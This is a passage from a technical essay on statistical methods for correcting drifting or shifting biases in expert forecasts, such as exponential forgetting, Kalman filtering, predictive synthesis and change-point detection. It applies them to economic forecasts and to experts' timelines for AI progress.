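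An analyst can adapt fixed share to recalibration by treating several corrections of the same forecast as separate experts. One correction might leave the AI expert's dates alone, another might shorten every predicted wait by a third, and another might lengthen it by half. If the AI expert's bias reverses, the weight can move to a different correction within a few outcomes.

### Evidence that forgetting helps

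Diebold and Pauly (1987) were among the first to test giving older errors less weight when the quality of forecasts changes. They used weighted regressions on a rolling record, and also let the combination weights follow a curve over time or vary at random. Wang and colleagues report that, in Diebold and Pauly's numerical examples, weights that changed over time made the combined forecasts substantially better when the individual forecasts underwent structural change.

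A later simulation shows when this improves forecasts and when it makes them worse. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) generated series of 150 values with breaks after the 50th and 100th. Each value depended on the previous four values before the first break, the previous two between the breaks, and only the previous one after the second break, with new random coefficients for each segment. They forecast each series with six simple models and combined the forecasts in several ways. They repeated the simulation 100 times and scored the last 100 values of each series. The table gives the average squared error relative to that of a plain average of the six forecasts, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

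| Data for estimating the weights | Regression | Bates–Granger | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 values | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 values | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

The Bates–Granger method weights each forecast by its past accuracy and ignores correlations between forecasts. AFTER is a cautious method that tries only to match the best single forecast. With the full record, all three methods lost to the plain average. Shortening the window to 20 turned AFTER from the worst of the three into the best, but it ruined the regression, which tries to estimate the ideal weight for every forecast and needs more data to do so. (Its score of 1.64 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.42.)

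Estimating one bias is much easier than estimating six regression weights, so in this respect recalibration resembles the methods that gained. But the breaks were large and certain to occur, and even the shorter window contained 20 outcomes, more than most AI experts have in their track records.

Real forecasts give weaker support. The corrections that had failed for Croushore and for Eva and Winkler still failed when based only on recent errors.

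### Choosing the rate of forgetting

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and see which would have worked best. Berrisch and Ziel recommend repeating this at every step and using the value with the lowest total loss so far. The test is fair because it uses only outcomes known at the time.

van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, compared this kind of search with a Bayesian alternative. They combined financial analysts' forecasts of quarterly revenue for 23 large technology companies, using 12 quarters of data to forecast the next one, for 24 quarters in turn. Their weights are e^(−r × age), where r is a discount rate and r = 0 means no forgetting. They tried rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which correspond to λ of 1, 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. In the Bayesian version the rate had a uniform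 prior between 0 and 1, and the data determined the rest.

Forgetting mostly did not help. The hit rate is the share of quarters in which a method correctly predicted whether revenue would come in above or below the analysts' plain average. A method designed to maximise the hit rate achieved 83.2% with no forgetting, and this fell steadily to 75.2% at the highest rate of forgetting. A method that minimised squared error had hit rates between 78.8% and 80.6% across all rates of forgetting. Bayesian estimates of the rate, r, averaged 0.10, a half-life of about seven quarters, but the most probable value was close to zero. Van Eijk and Ghosh call this weak evidence for discounting.

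The study doesn't rule out that giving older errors less weight helps over longer periods. It used only 12 quarters of data, which excluded errors more than three years old, and the lowest positive decay rate it tested cuts an error's weight by 22% every quarter. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a forecast from 2018 should count in 2026. But it suggests that forecasters in a settled line of work may keep much the same biases for three years, even in a fast-moving industry.

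A single AI expert's record is too short for either method. With only eight errors, which value of λ would have worked best is mostly a matter of luck. The analyst can do better by using one half-life for the whole panel while estimating a separate bias for each expert. Twelve experts with eight errors each provide 96 errors for choosing the half-life, though far fewer of these are independent if the same AI systems surprised everyone.

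### One rate for calm and for shocks

The most serious complaint about exponential forgetting is that any fixed λ is wrong much of the time. After a sudden change in bias, a fixed λ discounts old errors too slowly. With a long record and λ = 0.95, the estimate takes 45 new errors to close 90% of the gap between the old bias and the new one. Lowering λ to 0.8 reduces that to 11, but an AI expert might still need several years to accumulate that many outcomes.

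When the bias is stable, the same factor gives old errors too little weight. If the bias has not changed over 40 errors, a plain average has variance v/40, while exponential weights with λ = 0.8 have variance v/9, which is more than four times as large and does not shrink as more errors are added.

Defenders of forgetting can reply that an inexact compromise can still help. In the example with four old and four new errors, a power that was wrong by a factor of two still beat both keeping and dropping the old errors. An analyst can also run a fast and a slow rate side by side and use fixed share to shift weight to the fast one after a shock. But that shift happens only once the fast rate has produced better forecasts over several outcomes, and an AI expert may produce only that many in a year or two.

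The long-run form of the update is also a problem at the start of a record, because it moves the average by the same fraction after every error, whether the analyst has seen three errors or three hundred. Using the running totals S and W fixes this for a new record, but the totals don't measure how far an expert's bias is likely to have moved since the last outcome. A fixed λ in effect assumes that the bias drifts at a steady pace, and an analyst who wants to check or change that pace has to model the drift directly.

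## The case for modelling bias as a quantity that drifts

Two equations are enough to describe a drifting bias:

error(t) = b(t) + noise,

b(t) = b(t−1) + step.

The noise has variance v, as before. The step has mean zero and variance q, and is independent of the noise and of earlier steps. A path built from such steps is a random walk. The two equations together form a state-space model, in which an unseen state (the bias) changes over time and the analyst infers it from noisy observations (the errors).

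Like exponential forgetting, the model suits a forecaster whose bias changes gradually, in a direction the analyst can't predict. If q is 0, the bias never changes, and the model is the same as the constant-bias model. If q is far larger than v, only the latest error matters.

### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter updates the estimate of the bias after each error. Suppose the analyst's estimate after the last error was μ, with variance C, and the analyst then observes a new error e.

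1. Allow for drift. The estimate stays at μ, since the step could go either way, but its variance rises to R = C + q.
2. Compute the gain, G = R/(R + v). This is the fraction of any surprise that the analyst attributes to the bias and not to noise.
3. Move the estimate. The surprise is e − μ, and the new estimate is μ + G(e − μ).
4. Reduce the variance. The new variance is (1 − G)R.

The expert has four errors of +0.9 from before ChatGPT and four of −0.1 from after it. The analyst sets v to 0.5 and q to 0.05, and starts with a bias estimate of 0 and a variance of 0.25. After the four old errors, the estimate is +0.68 and its variance is 0.139. The fifth error, −0.1, is 0.78 below the estimate. Drift raises the variance to 0.189 and the gain is 0.27, so the estimate falls to +0.47. After the eighth error, it is +0.12, which corrects a ten-year forecast to 8.9 years.

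The answer depends heavily on q:

| Step variance q | Gain at the eighth error | Estimated bias | Standard deviation of the bias at the next forecast | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.32 | 0.22 | 7.3 years |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | +0.26 | 0.29 | 7.7 years |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | +0.12 | 0.43 | 8.9 years |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 10.4 years |

### Forgetting as a special case

An analyst who doesn't know what q should be can set the drift with a forgetting factor β, dividing the old variance by β instead of adding q to it, so that R = C/β. With β = 0.95, the variance grows by about 5% between errors. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, a review of methods for keeping medical prediction formulas up to date, describes this technique as a way to give old observations less weight.

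The result is exactly the exponential weighting of the previous section. When an analyst combines a prior with a new observation, the reciprocals of the variances add up:

1/(new C) = 1/R + 1/v = β/C + 1/v.

Multiply through by v and write W for v/C. The equation becomes

new W = βW + 1,

which is the rule for the running total of the weights. The gain equals 1/(new W), so step 3 becomes

new μ = (βWμ + e)/(new W).

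If S stands for Wμ, this means that the new S is βS + e, which is the rule for updating the running total of the weighted errors. In a long record, the gain settles at 1 − β.

Engineers have reached the same formula from a different starting point. *A Novel Online Sequential Extreme Learning Machine for Gas Utilization Ratio Prediction*, a paper on blast furnaces, minimises exponentially weighted squared errors and derives an update that divides the variance by the forgetting factor.

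The Kalman version starts slightly differently from the weighted average in the previous section. Its initial belief that the bias is near zero counts as v/s² imaginary errors of zero (two in the example), and these fade over time as the real errors do. In the previous section, the analyst shrank the weighted average towards zero afresh each time, so that pull never faded.

An analyst can use the equivalence to check whether a forgetting factor is plausible. In the long run, a factor of β implies a step variance of v(1 − β)²/β. With v = 0.5, a β of 0.95 implies a typical step of 0.036, which shifts the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait by less than 4% between outcomes. A β of 0.8 implies a typical step of 0.16, which shifts the ratio by about 17%.

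Discounting and a fixed q give very different answers when outcomes arrive in bursts. Suppose an expert made 1,000 short-range forecasts in 2016 and none since, and the analyst wants to estimate the expert's bias in 2026. The 2016 errors give an estimate of the 2016 bias with a variance of only v/1,000. With a half-life of two years, ten years of discounting multiply that variance by 32, so the old record is still as informative as about 31 new errors. With a fixed q of 0.05 a year, ten years of drift add 0.5 to the variance, and the whole record is only as informative as about one new error. The fixed q is more sensible here, because discounting makes the assumed drift proportional to the analyst's uncertainty, and the amount of data the analyst once had doesn't affect how fast the expert changes.

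### What the full model adds

The main advantage of this model over exponential weights is that its variance allows for changes in the bias. In a model with constant bias, the standard deviation of the estimate falls towards zero as errors accumulate. With q = 0.05, it never falls below about 0.37, however long the record, because the bias keeps changing while the analyst measures it. In the example, the 95% range for the ten-year forecast is 1.8 to 45 years, compared with 1.7 to 31 years under a constant bias, though this wider range is correct only if the value of q is.

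Gaps in the data are also easy to handle. For every step without an outcome, the analyst adds q to the variance and leaves the estimate unchanged. If the eight errors came once a year and the next one takes three years, the gain for that error is 0.36 instead of 0.27. The estimated bias stays at +0.12 during the gap, because a random walk has no tendency to return to zero. An analyst who thinks experts notice their biases and correct them can write b(t) = φ × b(t−1) + step, with φ below 1, but then has to choose φ as well. A φ of 0.8 roughly halves the bias in three steps.

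The model can also cover several forecasters, whose biases may drift together. Suppose two experts' biases each have a variance of 0.19, the correlation between them is 0.8, and an outcome arrives for only one expert. If the surprise is −1, the filter lowers that expert's estimated bias by 0.28 and the other's by 0.22. This helps with AI experts, many of whom have made hardly any forecasts that can be scored yet.

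### Dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis

McAlinn and West put these pieces together in a method that they call dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis. It predicts the outcome y directly, using a regression on the forecasts of J forecasters:

y(t) = θ₀(t) + θ₁(t) x₁(t) + … + θ_J(t) x_J(t) + noise.

The intercept θ₀ and the coefficients θ₁ to θ_J all follow random walks. The variance of the noise also changes over time, so the model can account for periods when everyone's errors get bigger.

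The inputs x₁ to x_J are latent, or unobserved, exact predictions. Each forecaster supplies a probability distribution, which McAlinn and West treat as the distribution of that forecaster's exact prediction. The regression describes what the decision maker would believe if she knew all the exact predictions. Since she doesn't, she averages over their possible values, so a vague forecast enters as an uncertain input. With a single forecaster whose coefficient is fixed at 1, the equation reduces to y − x = θ₀ + noise, which is the drifting-bias model again.

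Gibbs sampling fits the model by alternating between two steps. Given values for the latent inputs, a Kalman filter runs forward through the record, and a backward pass then draws a plausible history of the coefficients. Given those coefficients, the sampler draws new inputs that fit both the forecasts and the outcomes. After thousands of rounds, the draws approximate the joint posterior distribution of the coefficients and inputs. The whole procedure repeats whenever a new outcome arrives. The sampled inputs also show how much the forecasters duplicate one another.

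Many combination methods force the weights to be positive and to sum to one. McAlinn and West reject these constraints. Suppose three AI experts expect a milestone in 8, 10 and 12 years and it arrives in five. Every such weighted average of their forecasts lies between 8 and 12, so none could have been right, but an unrestricted regression can go outside that range. A drifting intercept would be enough to correct an error of constant size, even with weights that sum to one. Free coefficients also allow for errors that grow with the forecast. The method starts with an intercept of zero and coefficients of 1/J for J experts, so it begins as a plain average and moves away from it as evidence arrives.

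Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, point out that a decision maker can correct a forecast for a known bias before combining it with others, or build the shift into the combination rule. The regression builds the shift into the rule and keeps re-estimating it.

### The test on US inflation

McAlinn and West tested the method on quarterly US data from 1961 to 2014. Their four forecasters were statistical models of inflation. M1 used the previous quarter's inflation, and M3 used inflation from the previous three quarters. M4 used the previous quarter's inflation, short-term interest rate and unemployment, and M2 used the same three variables from the previous three quarters. The four models trained on data up to early 1977, and the combination methods then learned from the models' forecasts up to the end of 1989. The test covered the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014.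 It used only data that would have been available at the time, though in its later, revised form.

The forgetting factor for the coefficients was 0.95 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.99 for forecasts four quarters ahead, giving half-lives of about 3.4 and 17 years. The factor for the noise variance was 0.99 in both cases.

In the table, BPS is the version built for one-quarter forecasts and BPS(4) is the version built for four-quarter forecasts. The percentages show how far each squared error exceeds that of BPS at one quarter and BPS(4) at four quarters. The last three columns compare whole distributions. For each method, they sum the log of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome over the 100 quarters, then subtract the same sum for the version of BPS named in the heading. A negative number means that version of BPS did better.

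| Method | Squared error, one quarter | Squared error, four quarters | Log score, one quarter, against BPS | Log score, four quarters, against BPS | Log score, four quarters, against BPS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.0634 (+23.8%) | 0.4227 (+14.7%) | −13.84 | +71.43 | −94.56 |
| M2 | 0.0598 (+16.8%) | 0.4156 (+12.8%) | −8.55 | +68.16 | −97.82 |
| M3 | 0.0616 (+20.3%) | 0.4208 (+14.2%) | −9.06 | +60.08 | −105.90 |
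| M4 | 0.0811 (+58.4%) | 0.4880 (+32.4%) | −22.71 | +67.46 | −98.53 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 (+20.5%) | 0.4882 (+32.5%) | −9.00 | +65.65 | −100.33 |
| Equal weights, densities | 0.0575 (+12.3%) | 0.4275 (+16.0%) | −8.84 | +85.50 | −80.48 |
| Equal weights, log densities | 0.0579 (+13.1%) | 0.4275 (+16.0%) | −7.86 | +68.23 | −97.75 |
| DeCo, a rival with changing weights | 0.0571 (+11.5%) | 0.4156 (+12.8%) | – | – | – |
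| BPS | 0.0512 | 0.4001 (+8.6%) | – | – | – |
| BPS(4) | – | 0.3686 | – | – | – |

The version of BPS built for the forecast horizon had a squared error at least 10% lower than that of every model and every rival method. McAlinn and West attribute most of the improvement in one-quarter-ahead forecasts to quick adaptation around shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis, when BPS sharply reduced its reliance on M3. Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, had put nearly all its weight on M3 before the test began.

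When McAlinn and West ran the one-quarter version forward to forecast four quarters ahead, its point forecasts were good but its ranges were far too narrow, and every rival gave the outcomes a higher probability density. To correct this, they fitted a separate model for each horizon. The four-quarter model, BPS(4), is fitted only to forecasts made four quarters ahead and shares no coefficients with BPS, the one-quarter model. They see no reason to link the two, since a model that forecasts well in the short run may be useless in the long run. Every horizon therefore needs its own record, which is harder to provide for an analyst with a few AI experts' forecasts than for an economist with 50 years of quarterly data.

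McAlinn and West advise keeping forgetting factors between 0.9 and 0.99. If the factor is too low, the model fits noise, which may slightly improve short-range forecasts but makes long-range ones quite poor. If it is too close to 1, the model adapts too slowly. They chose a higher factor for the four-quarter version because they expected the four simple models to contain little useful information that far ahead. They suggest watching the coefficients during a training period, then raising the factor if they jump around and lowering it if they hardly move. They picked their values after trying several, partly for their accuracy, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. However, they report that nearby values lead to the same conclusions.

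The four forecasters in this test were all statistical models. Unlike people, they don't read their own track records, feel embarrassed by them, or miss surveys.

### Forecasters who come and go

Human forecasters often miss surveys. More than 130 have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and many respond for a few quarters, stop, and return years later. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, including McAlinn, 2026) adapts the method to such a panel. The usual practice is to average whatever forecasts come in, but that average can jump just because a pessimist didn't respond.

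They solve this by keeping an unseen prediction in the model for every forecaster, including those who haven't answered. When a forecaster drops out, the model estimates the missing prediction from the others. If the absent forecaster usually agreed with someone who remains, most of the absent forecaster's coefficient is added to that person's. If not, the intercept absorbs it. In both cases, the range widens because information has been lost. When a forecaster joins, the analyst gives the newcomer a starting coefficient and adjusts the others so that the arrival alone does not change the combined forecast.

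Johnson and colleagues tested this on forecasts of euro-area inflation one year ahead, using the 16 forecasters who had answered most often over 99 quarters from 2000. They used the first 42 quarters, with gaps filled by interpolation, to start the model and the remaining 57 to test it. When they assumed a high correlation between the forecasters' unseen predictions, the model's typical error was 7% to 8% lower than that of an equal-weight average. The distributions improved much more. Their total log score was 32 to 33 points higher, which means they gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times the probability density in an average quarter. Repeating each absent forecaster's last answer did worse than equal weights, with a typical error 3% higher and a log score 8 points lower.

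However, the method gained most of its lead during the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed. In the middle of the test period, it did worse than the plain average. The results also depended on the assumed correlation, in opposite ways for the two quantities that Johnson and colleagues tried. The table shows the typical error relative to equal weights, with the gain in log score in brackets, when newcomers start with a coefficient of zero.

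| Assumed correlation | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 (+30.1) | 0.62 (+12.9) |
| 0.5 | 0.93 (+32.0) | 0.92 (+7.5) |
| 0.9 | 0.93 (+32.2) | 0.95 (+6.1) |
| 0.99 | 0.93 (+31.9) | 0.95 (+6.0) |

Assuming a correlation of zero gave the best results for unemployment but made the inflation forecasts 16% worse than a plain average, and an analyst would have had no obvious way to know this in advance. A correlation of 0.5 would have been a safe choice for both. Assuming at least some correlation is also more realistic, since the forecasters' errors were strongly correlated. Zero would be hard to defend for AI experts, who read the same papers and use the same systems.

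### How the bias in US forecasts has moved

The bias in economic forecasts changes over time. It reversed in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts around 1980, and more recently in the inflation projections that members of the Fed's policy committee publish. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found that the members' projections were significantly too high from 2012 to 2020 and significantly too low from 2021 to 2023.

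The committee's habits hardly changed between those periods. In both, the first projection for any year was close to 2%, the Fed's target, and members then revised it too slowly as data came in. Inflation averaged 1.3% in the first period and 4.6% in the second, so the same habits produced projections that were too high in the first and too low in the second. Something similar could happen with AI. An expert who always expects next year's progress to match the long-run average will be too pessimistic in fast years and too optimistic in slow ones.

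The errors also grew. According to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025), private forecasters' one-year-ahead projections of core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) missed by an average of 0.34 percentage points before the pandemic and 1.54 points from 2020 on. The committee's misses grew from 0.28 to 1.39 points. A model with a drifting bias and a fixed noise variance would have greatly understated the uncertainty in 2021, which is a reason to let the noise variance drift as well.

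All of this shows that biases change, but not that they drift. In *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, Capistrán Carmona (2005) used formal tests on the Fed staff's forecasts from 1968 to 1998 and found breaks around 1975 and 1979. Over the full record, past errors helped predict later ones, as they would if the bias drifted. But almost all of that connection disappeared once he split the record at the breaks. If the bias had been drifting within each period, errors close together in time should still have resembled each other. A few jumps therefore fit the data better than many small steps.

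He also offers a reason for the jumps. The second break coincides with Paul Volcker's appointment as chairman of the Fed. Volcker was determined to bring inflation down, and Capistrán Carmona estimates that from then on the Fed treated an inflation forecast that was too low as four times as bad as one that was too high, when earlier it had treated it as only a third as bad. A forecaster who considers one kind of error worse than the other will shade forecasts on purpose, and the shading can change suddenly when that preference does. Some AI experts have similar reasons to shade their forecasts. Someone who worries about being unprepared may prefer to name an early date, and a new job or public role could change that preference quickly.

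### Learning the step size from few outcomes

For a single AI expert, the most serious practical problem is choosing q. The table at the start of this section showed that the corrected forecast runs from 7.3 to 10.4 years as q goes from 0 to 0.25, and the eight errors give very little evidence about which value is right. With v fixed at 0.5, those errors are only 1.2 times as probable under a constant bias as under a q of 0.05, and 2.4 times as probable as under a q of 0.25. The evidence doesn't favour drift even though the averages of the two periods differ by a full point, a difference that noise alone would match or exceed only about 5% of the time. This is because the errors in this example don't vary at all within each period, so their overall scatter is smaller than noise alone would normally produce, and a drifting bias would add to it.

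Even economists who have long records to work from tend to set the rate of drift by judgement. McAlinn and West chose their forgetting factors by hand, and Johnson and colleagues took theirs from earlier work.

An analyst can average over several values of q instead of relying on one. If the four values in the table are equally likely at the start, their probabilities after the eight errors are 31%, 30%, 26% and 13%, from the smallest q to the largest. The average estimated bias is then +0.20, which corrects a forecast of ten years to 8.2 years. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends as much on the choice of the four values as on the data. As with the half-life, the analyst can use one q for a whole panel and so estimate it from more errors, though not all of them are independent.

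This record is too short to fit the full regression. With twelve experts, the regression has thirteen drifting coefficients. McAlinn and West's had only five, and they fitted it to 51 quarters of data before the test began. An analyst can realistically use the simple model with one bias per expert, and perhaps a common component that moves everyone's bias together.

### Random walks and jumps

A random walk with small steps can't represent a sudden jump. The gain depends on q, v and the number of errors so far, but not on the size of the latest surprise, so the filter adjusts its bias estimate by the same fraction of the surprise whether it is large or small. The filter's variance doesn't depend on the size of the surprise either, so an expert who suddenly misses by three times the usual amount gets the same standard deviation as one who performs as usual.

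For example, in December 2020 the Fed committee's median projection of core inflation for 2021 was 1.8%, and the outcome was 4.5%. Suppose an analyst had previously estimated the bias at −0.25 points, about the size of a typical miss before the pandemic, and used a gain of 0.2. The error of +2.7 would have moved the estimate to +0.34. A year later the committee projected 2.7% for 2022. The analyst would have corrected that to 3.0%, but the outcome was 4.7%, which would have raised the estimated bias to +0.67. The correction would therefore have been too small while the committee was underpredicting inflation, and it would have continued after 2022, when the committee's projections were again fairly close to the outcomes.

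Raising the gain doesn't solve the problem, because the filter would then overreact to every unusual error in calm times. The alternative is to let the gain depend on the size of the surprise, and the literature proposes opposite ways of doing this. Zanetti Chini (2023), in *Can we estimate macroforecasters' mis-behavior?*, studied the bias in forecasts of US economic growth since 1969 and built a Kalman filter that treats surprises normally up to a threshold, gives them less and less weight beyond it, and ignores them past a second threshold. In a test from 1990 to 2020, this filter's typical error was 17% lower than the standard filter's for professional forecasts one quarter ahead. The improvement was about 1% or less for forecasts two and three quarters ahead, and the result was slightly worse for forecasts one year ahead.

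Ignoring a large surprise is right only if it was a freak event rather than a change in the forecaster. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* describes a model that instead forgets more of the past when a new observation looks improbable. According to the paper, Kalman filters are often too inflexible for real signals, and telling an outlier from a real change usually depends on arbitrary assumptions about how stable the world is. An analyst can't tell which has happened from one surprising error by an AI expert. Three or four errors in the same direction make it much easier, but with AI forecasts those may take years to appear.

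Some changes in bias may follow conditions that an analyst can observe. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds that the bank predicts too much or too little inflation depending on the state of the economy, and tries corrections that depend on that state. One of them, based on a regression of outcomes on forecasts, consistently failed to improve the forecasts. If the bias switches back and forth with the state of the economy, a random walk is the wrong model, because after each switch its estimate of the bias still reflects the previous state and has to adjust again.

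Defenders of the drifting-bias model respond to the problem of jumps by pointing out that the analyst can adjust the model by hand. McAlinn and West encourage users to change the estimates or the forgetting factors when they know something has happened. In the example, the analyst could keep q at 0.05 for ordinary steps but raise the variance to 0.5 for the single step between the fourth and fifth errors, when ChatGPT appeared. The gain at the fifth error then rises from 0.27 to 0.56, the estimated bias after the eighth is almost exactly zero, and the ten-year forecast stays at ten years instead of falling to 8.9. To do this, the analyst has to know when the change happened and have good reason to think it affected this particular expert.

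## The case for starting afresh after a sudden change

Widening the variance at the release of ChatGPT is a mild form of starting afresh. A more radical view is that when the field changes, earlier errors come from a different process, so an analyst should drop them and begin a new record. An expert's errors about systems built for one narrow task may be a poor guide to the same expert's forecasts for general-purpose chatbots.

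Supporters of starting afresh object most to gradual forgetting because it makes the correction least accurate just after the bias jumps, when people most want to know how much to trust the experts.

### The best weight for the old errors

Suppose an expert has n₁ old errors and n₂ new ones, all with noise of variance v, and the bias moved by δ in between. The analyst estimates the present bias as

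w × (old average) + (1 − w) × (new average).

The old average is off target by δ, so the estimate is off by wδ. Adding the noise in both averages gives an expected squared error of

w²(δ² + v/n₁) + (1 − w)² v/n₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (v/n₂) / (δ² + v/n₁ + v/n₂).

Take v = 0.09, which is less noise than in the earlier examples, with six old errors and three new ones.

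| Shift δ | Best weight w | Squared error, best weight | Squared error, old errors dropped | Squared error, all errors equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.228 |

On the log timing scale, a shift of 0.7 doubles the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait. Even then the best weight is above zero, so a real break seldom justifies ignoring the old errors completely. But after a shift that large, dropping them raises the squared error very little, while keeping them at full weight raises it enormously. After a shift of only 0.1, dropping them more than doubles the squared error.

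*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derived this result for economic forecasts. In this simple case, the result agrees with Reznik's later formula for power priors. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) had already proposed keeping all the data and giving each interval between breaks its own weight.

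In one example from Pesaran and colleagues, only five of 100 observations come after the break. If the break is half the size of the typical noise, the best weights cut the squared forecast error by 10% compared with a plain average of all 100 observations, while using only the five new ones cuts it by 3%. If the break is twice the size of the noise, both methods cut the error by 74%. Exponential weights with a forgetting factor of 0.95 do far worse after the larger break, because 77% of the total weight still falls on observations from before the break.

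With more than one break, the latest period shouldn't always get the highest weight. Pesaran and colleagues show that if the bias was higher than it is now in one earlier period and lower in another, extra weight on one of those periods can offset the error introduced by the other.

### When nobody knows the size or date of the break

These results assume that the analyst knows δ. The observed difference between the two averages tends to exaggerate it, because noise pushes the averages apart even when the bias hasn't changed. In the example, noise alone gives the squared difference an average of 0.045. An analyst who substitutes that for δ² gets a weight of 0.33, half of what it should be. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting 0.045 from the squared difference and using zero if the result is negative.

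Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, study the same trade-off in choosing how far back the data for a regression should go. They show that the regression should include more data from before the break when the shift is small, when little time has passed since the break, and when the noise has increased. For instance, if the variance of the new errors in the example rises to 0.36 while that of the old errors stays at 0.09, the best weight on the old average after a shift of 0.1 rises from 0.55 to 0.83.

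They then ran simulations, with 5,000 series for each set-up, in which the forecaster had to estimate the break. A method that balanced bias against noise usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because it relied on poor estimates of both the break's date and its size. When a large break came after the 75th of 100 values, the average estimated date was the 62nd. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, without estimating a date, worked better.

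Pesaran and colleagues find that estimating the date of a change correctly generally matters more than estimating its size correctly. They suggest finding the best weights for each possible date and averaging them. When they forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on an estimated date did poorly, and the averaged weights gave the largest improvement over equal weighting.

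### Change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, offer a way to look for breaks as the data arrive without committing to a single date. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last break. Applied to forecast errors, it works like this:

1. Start with a run length of zero and a prior for the bias.
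2. When a new error arrives, calculate its probability density under each run length, using only the errors in that run.
3. Multiply the probability of each run length by that density.
4. Divide each result in two. A share H, called the hazard, goes to a run length of zero, in case a break has just happened. The rest goes to a run that is one error longer.
5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
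6. Update the estimated bias for each run length, and correct the next forecast with the average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an expert makes six errors of +0.7 and then three of zero. The analyst uses a v of 0.09, a prior variance s² of 0.25 and a hazard of 0.1, or one break per ten errors on average. The table compares the resulting corrections with those from exponential forgetting and from assuming a constant bias.

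| Errors so far | Probability of a break between the sixth error and the latest | Change-point correction | Forgetting factor 0.8 | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | – | +0.59 | +0.64 | +0.66 |
| Seven | 0.31 | +0.33 | +0.48 | +0.57 |
| Eight | 0.65 | +0.14 | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Nine | 0.81 | +0.05 | +0.28 | +0.45 |

After the ninth error, the change-point method corrects a ten-year forecast to 9.5 years, compared with 7.5 years for exponential forgetting and 6.4 years if the bias is assumed constant. The change-point method treats a large surprise as evidence that the bias has changed suddenly, which a Kalman filter with a fixed step size does not do.

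The hazard strongly affects the results when the record is this short. If the analyst expects one break in every fifty errors, the probability of a break after the ninth error is 0.54 instead of 0.81, and the correction is +0.19. Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on much longer series, including one of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, for which they assumed an average of 250 measurements between breaks. Nobody has a comparable record of AI forecasts from which to estimate how often experts' biases jump.

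Adams and MacKay also assume that the values before and after a break are unrelated, so when a run contains only the three new errors, the six old ones get no weight. This hardly matters after a shift of 0.7, because the best weight for the old errors is only 0.06. It would matter more after a small shift, but then the algorithm would seldom assign a high probability to a break and would keep using most of the record.

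### Regimes that can return

A regime-switching model suits a forecaster whose bias alternates between a few levels. The analyst specifies or estimates the bias in each regime and the probability of switching between regimes, then updates the probability of each regime after each new forecast error.

This can be faster than change-point detection because the analyst already knows what the other regime looks like. Suppose the two biases are +0.7 and zero, v is 0.09, and there is a 10% chance of a switch between errors. If the analyst is 95% sure that the bias is +0.7, an error of zero raises the probability of the other regime from 5% to 71%, and a second raises it to 97%. Old errors become useful again if an old regime, such as a slow period for AI, returns.

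The regimes are hard to estimate. If an AI expert's record contains only one apparent change, the analyst can't tell how often the regimes alternate or whether the earlier one will return.

### A test on European forecasters

Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, tested a method of combining forecasts that allows for breaks. They used two-quarter-ahead forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, covering about 95 quarters from 1999. The forecasts came from 59 people for economic growth, 56 for inflation and 45 for unemployment. Lee and Seregina left out anyone who had missed more than 45% of the surveys and filled the remaining gaps statistically.

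Their method separates the errors that forecasters share from those specific to each person. It then estimates combination weights for each period between breaks, with a penalty that pulls the estimates for neighbouring periods together. With no penalty, the weights for the latest period depend only on that period's data, while a very large penalty nearly pools the periods. Lee and Seregina chose the penalty that worked best in the last third of the training data. They allowed up to three breaks and trained the method on rolling windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 quarters.

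For growth and inflation, the version with breaks was always among the statistically best methods at the 90% confidence level. For unemployment, the version without breaks did better. Lee and Seregina's explanation is that growth and inflation changed sharply after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, but unemployment had no strong breaks.

Their results are only somewhat encouraging for AI forecasts, because even the shortest training window had 20 outcomes for each forecaster. Lee and Seregina also note that breaks near the end of a sample are hard to detect, and an analyst correcting today's forecasts is always at the end of the sample.

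### Widening the prior on a known date

In McAlinn and West's model, an analyst who knows the date of a change can enlarge the random step for that date alone.

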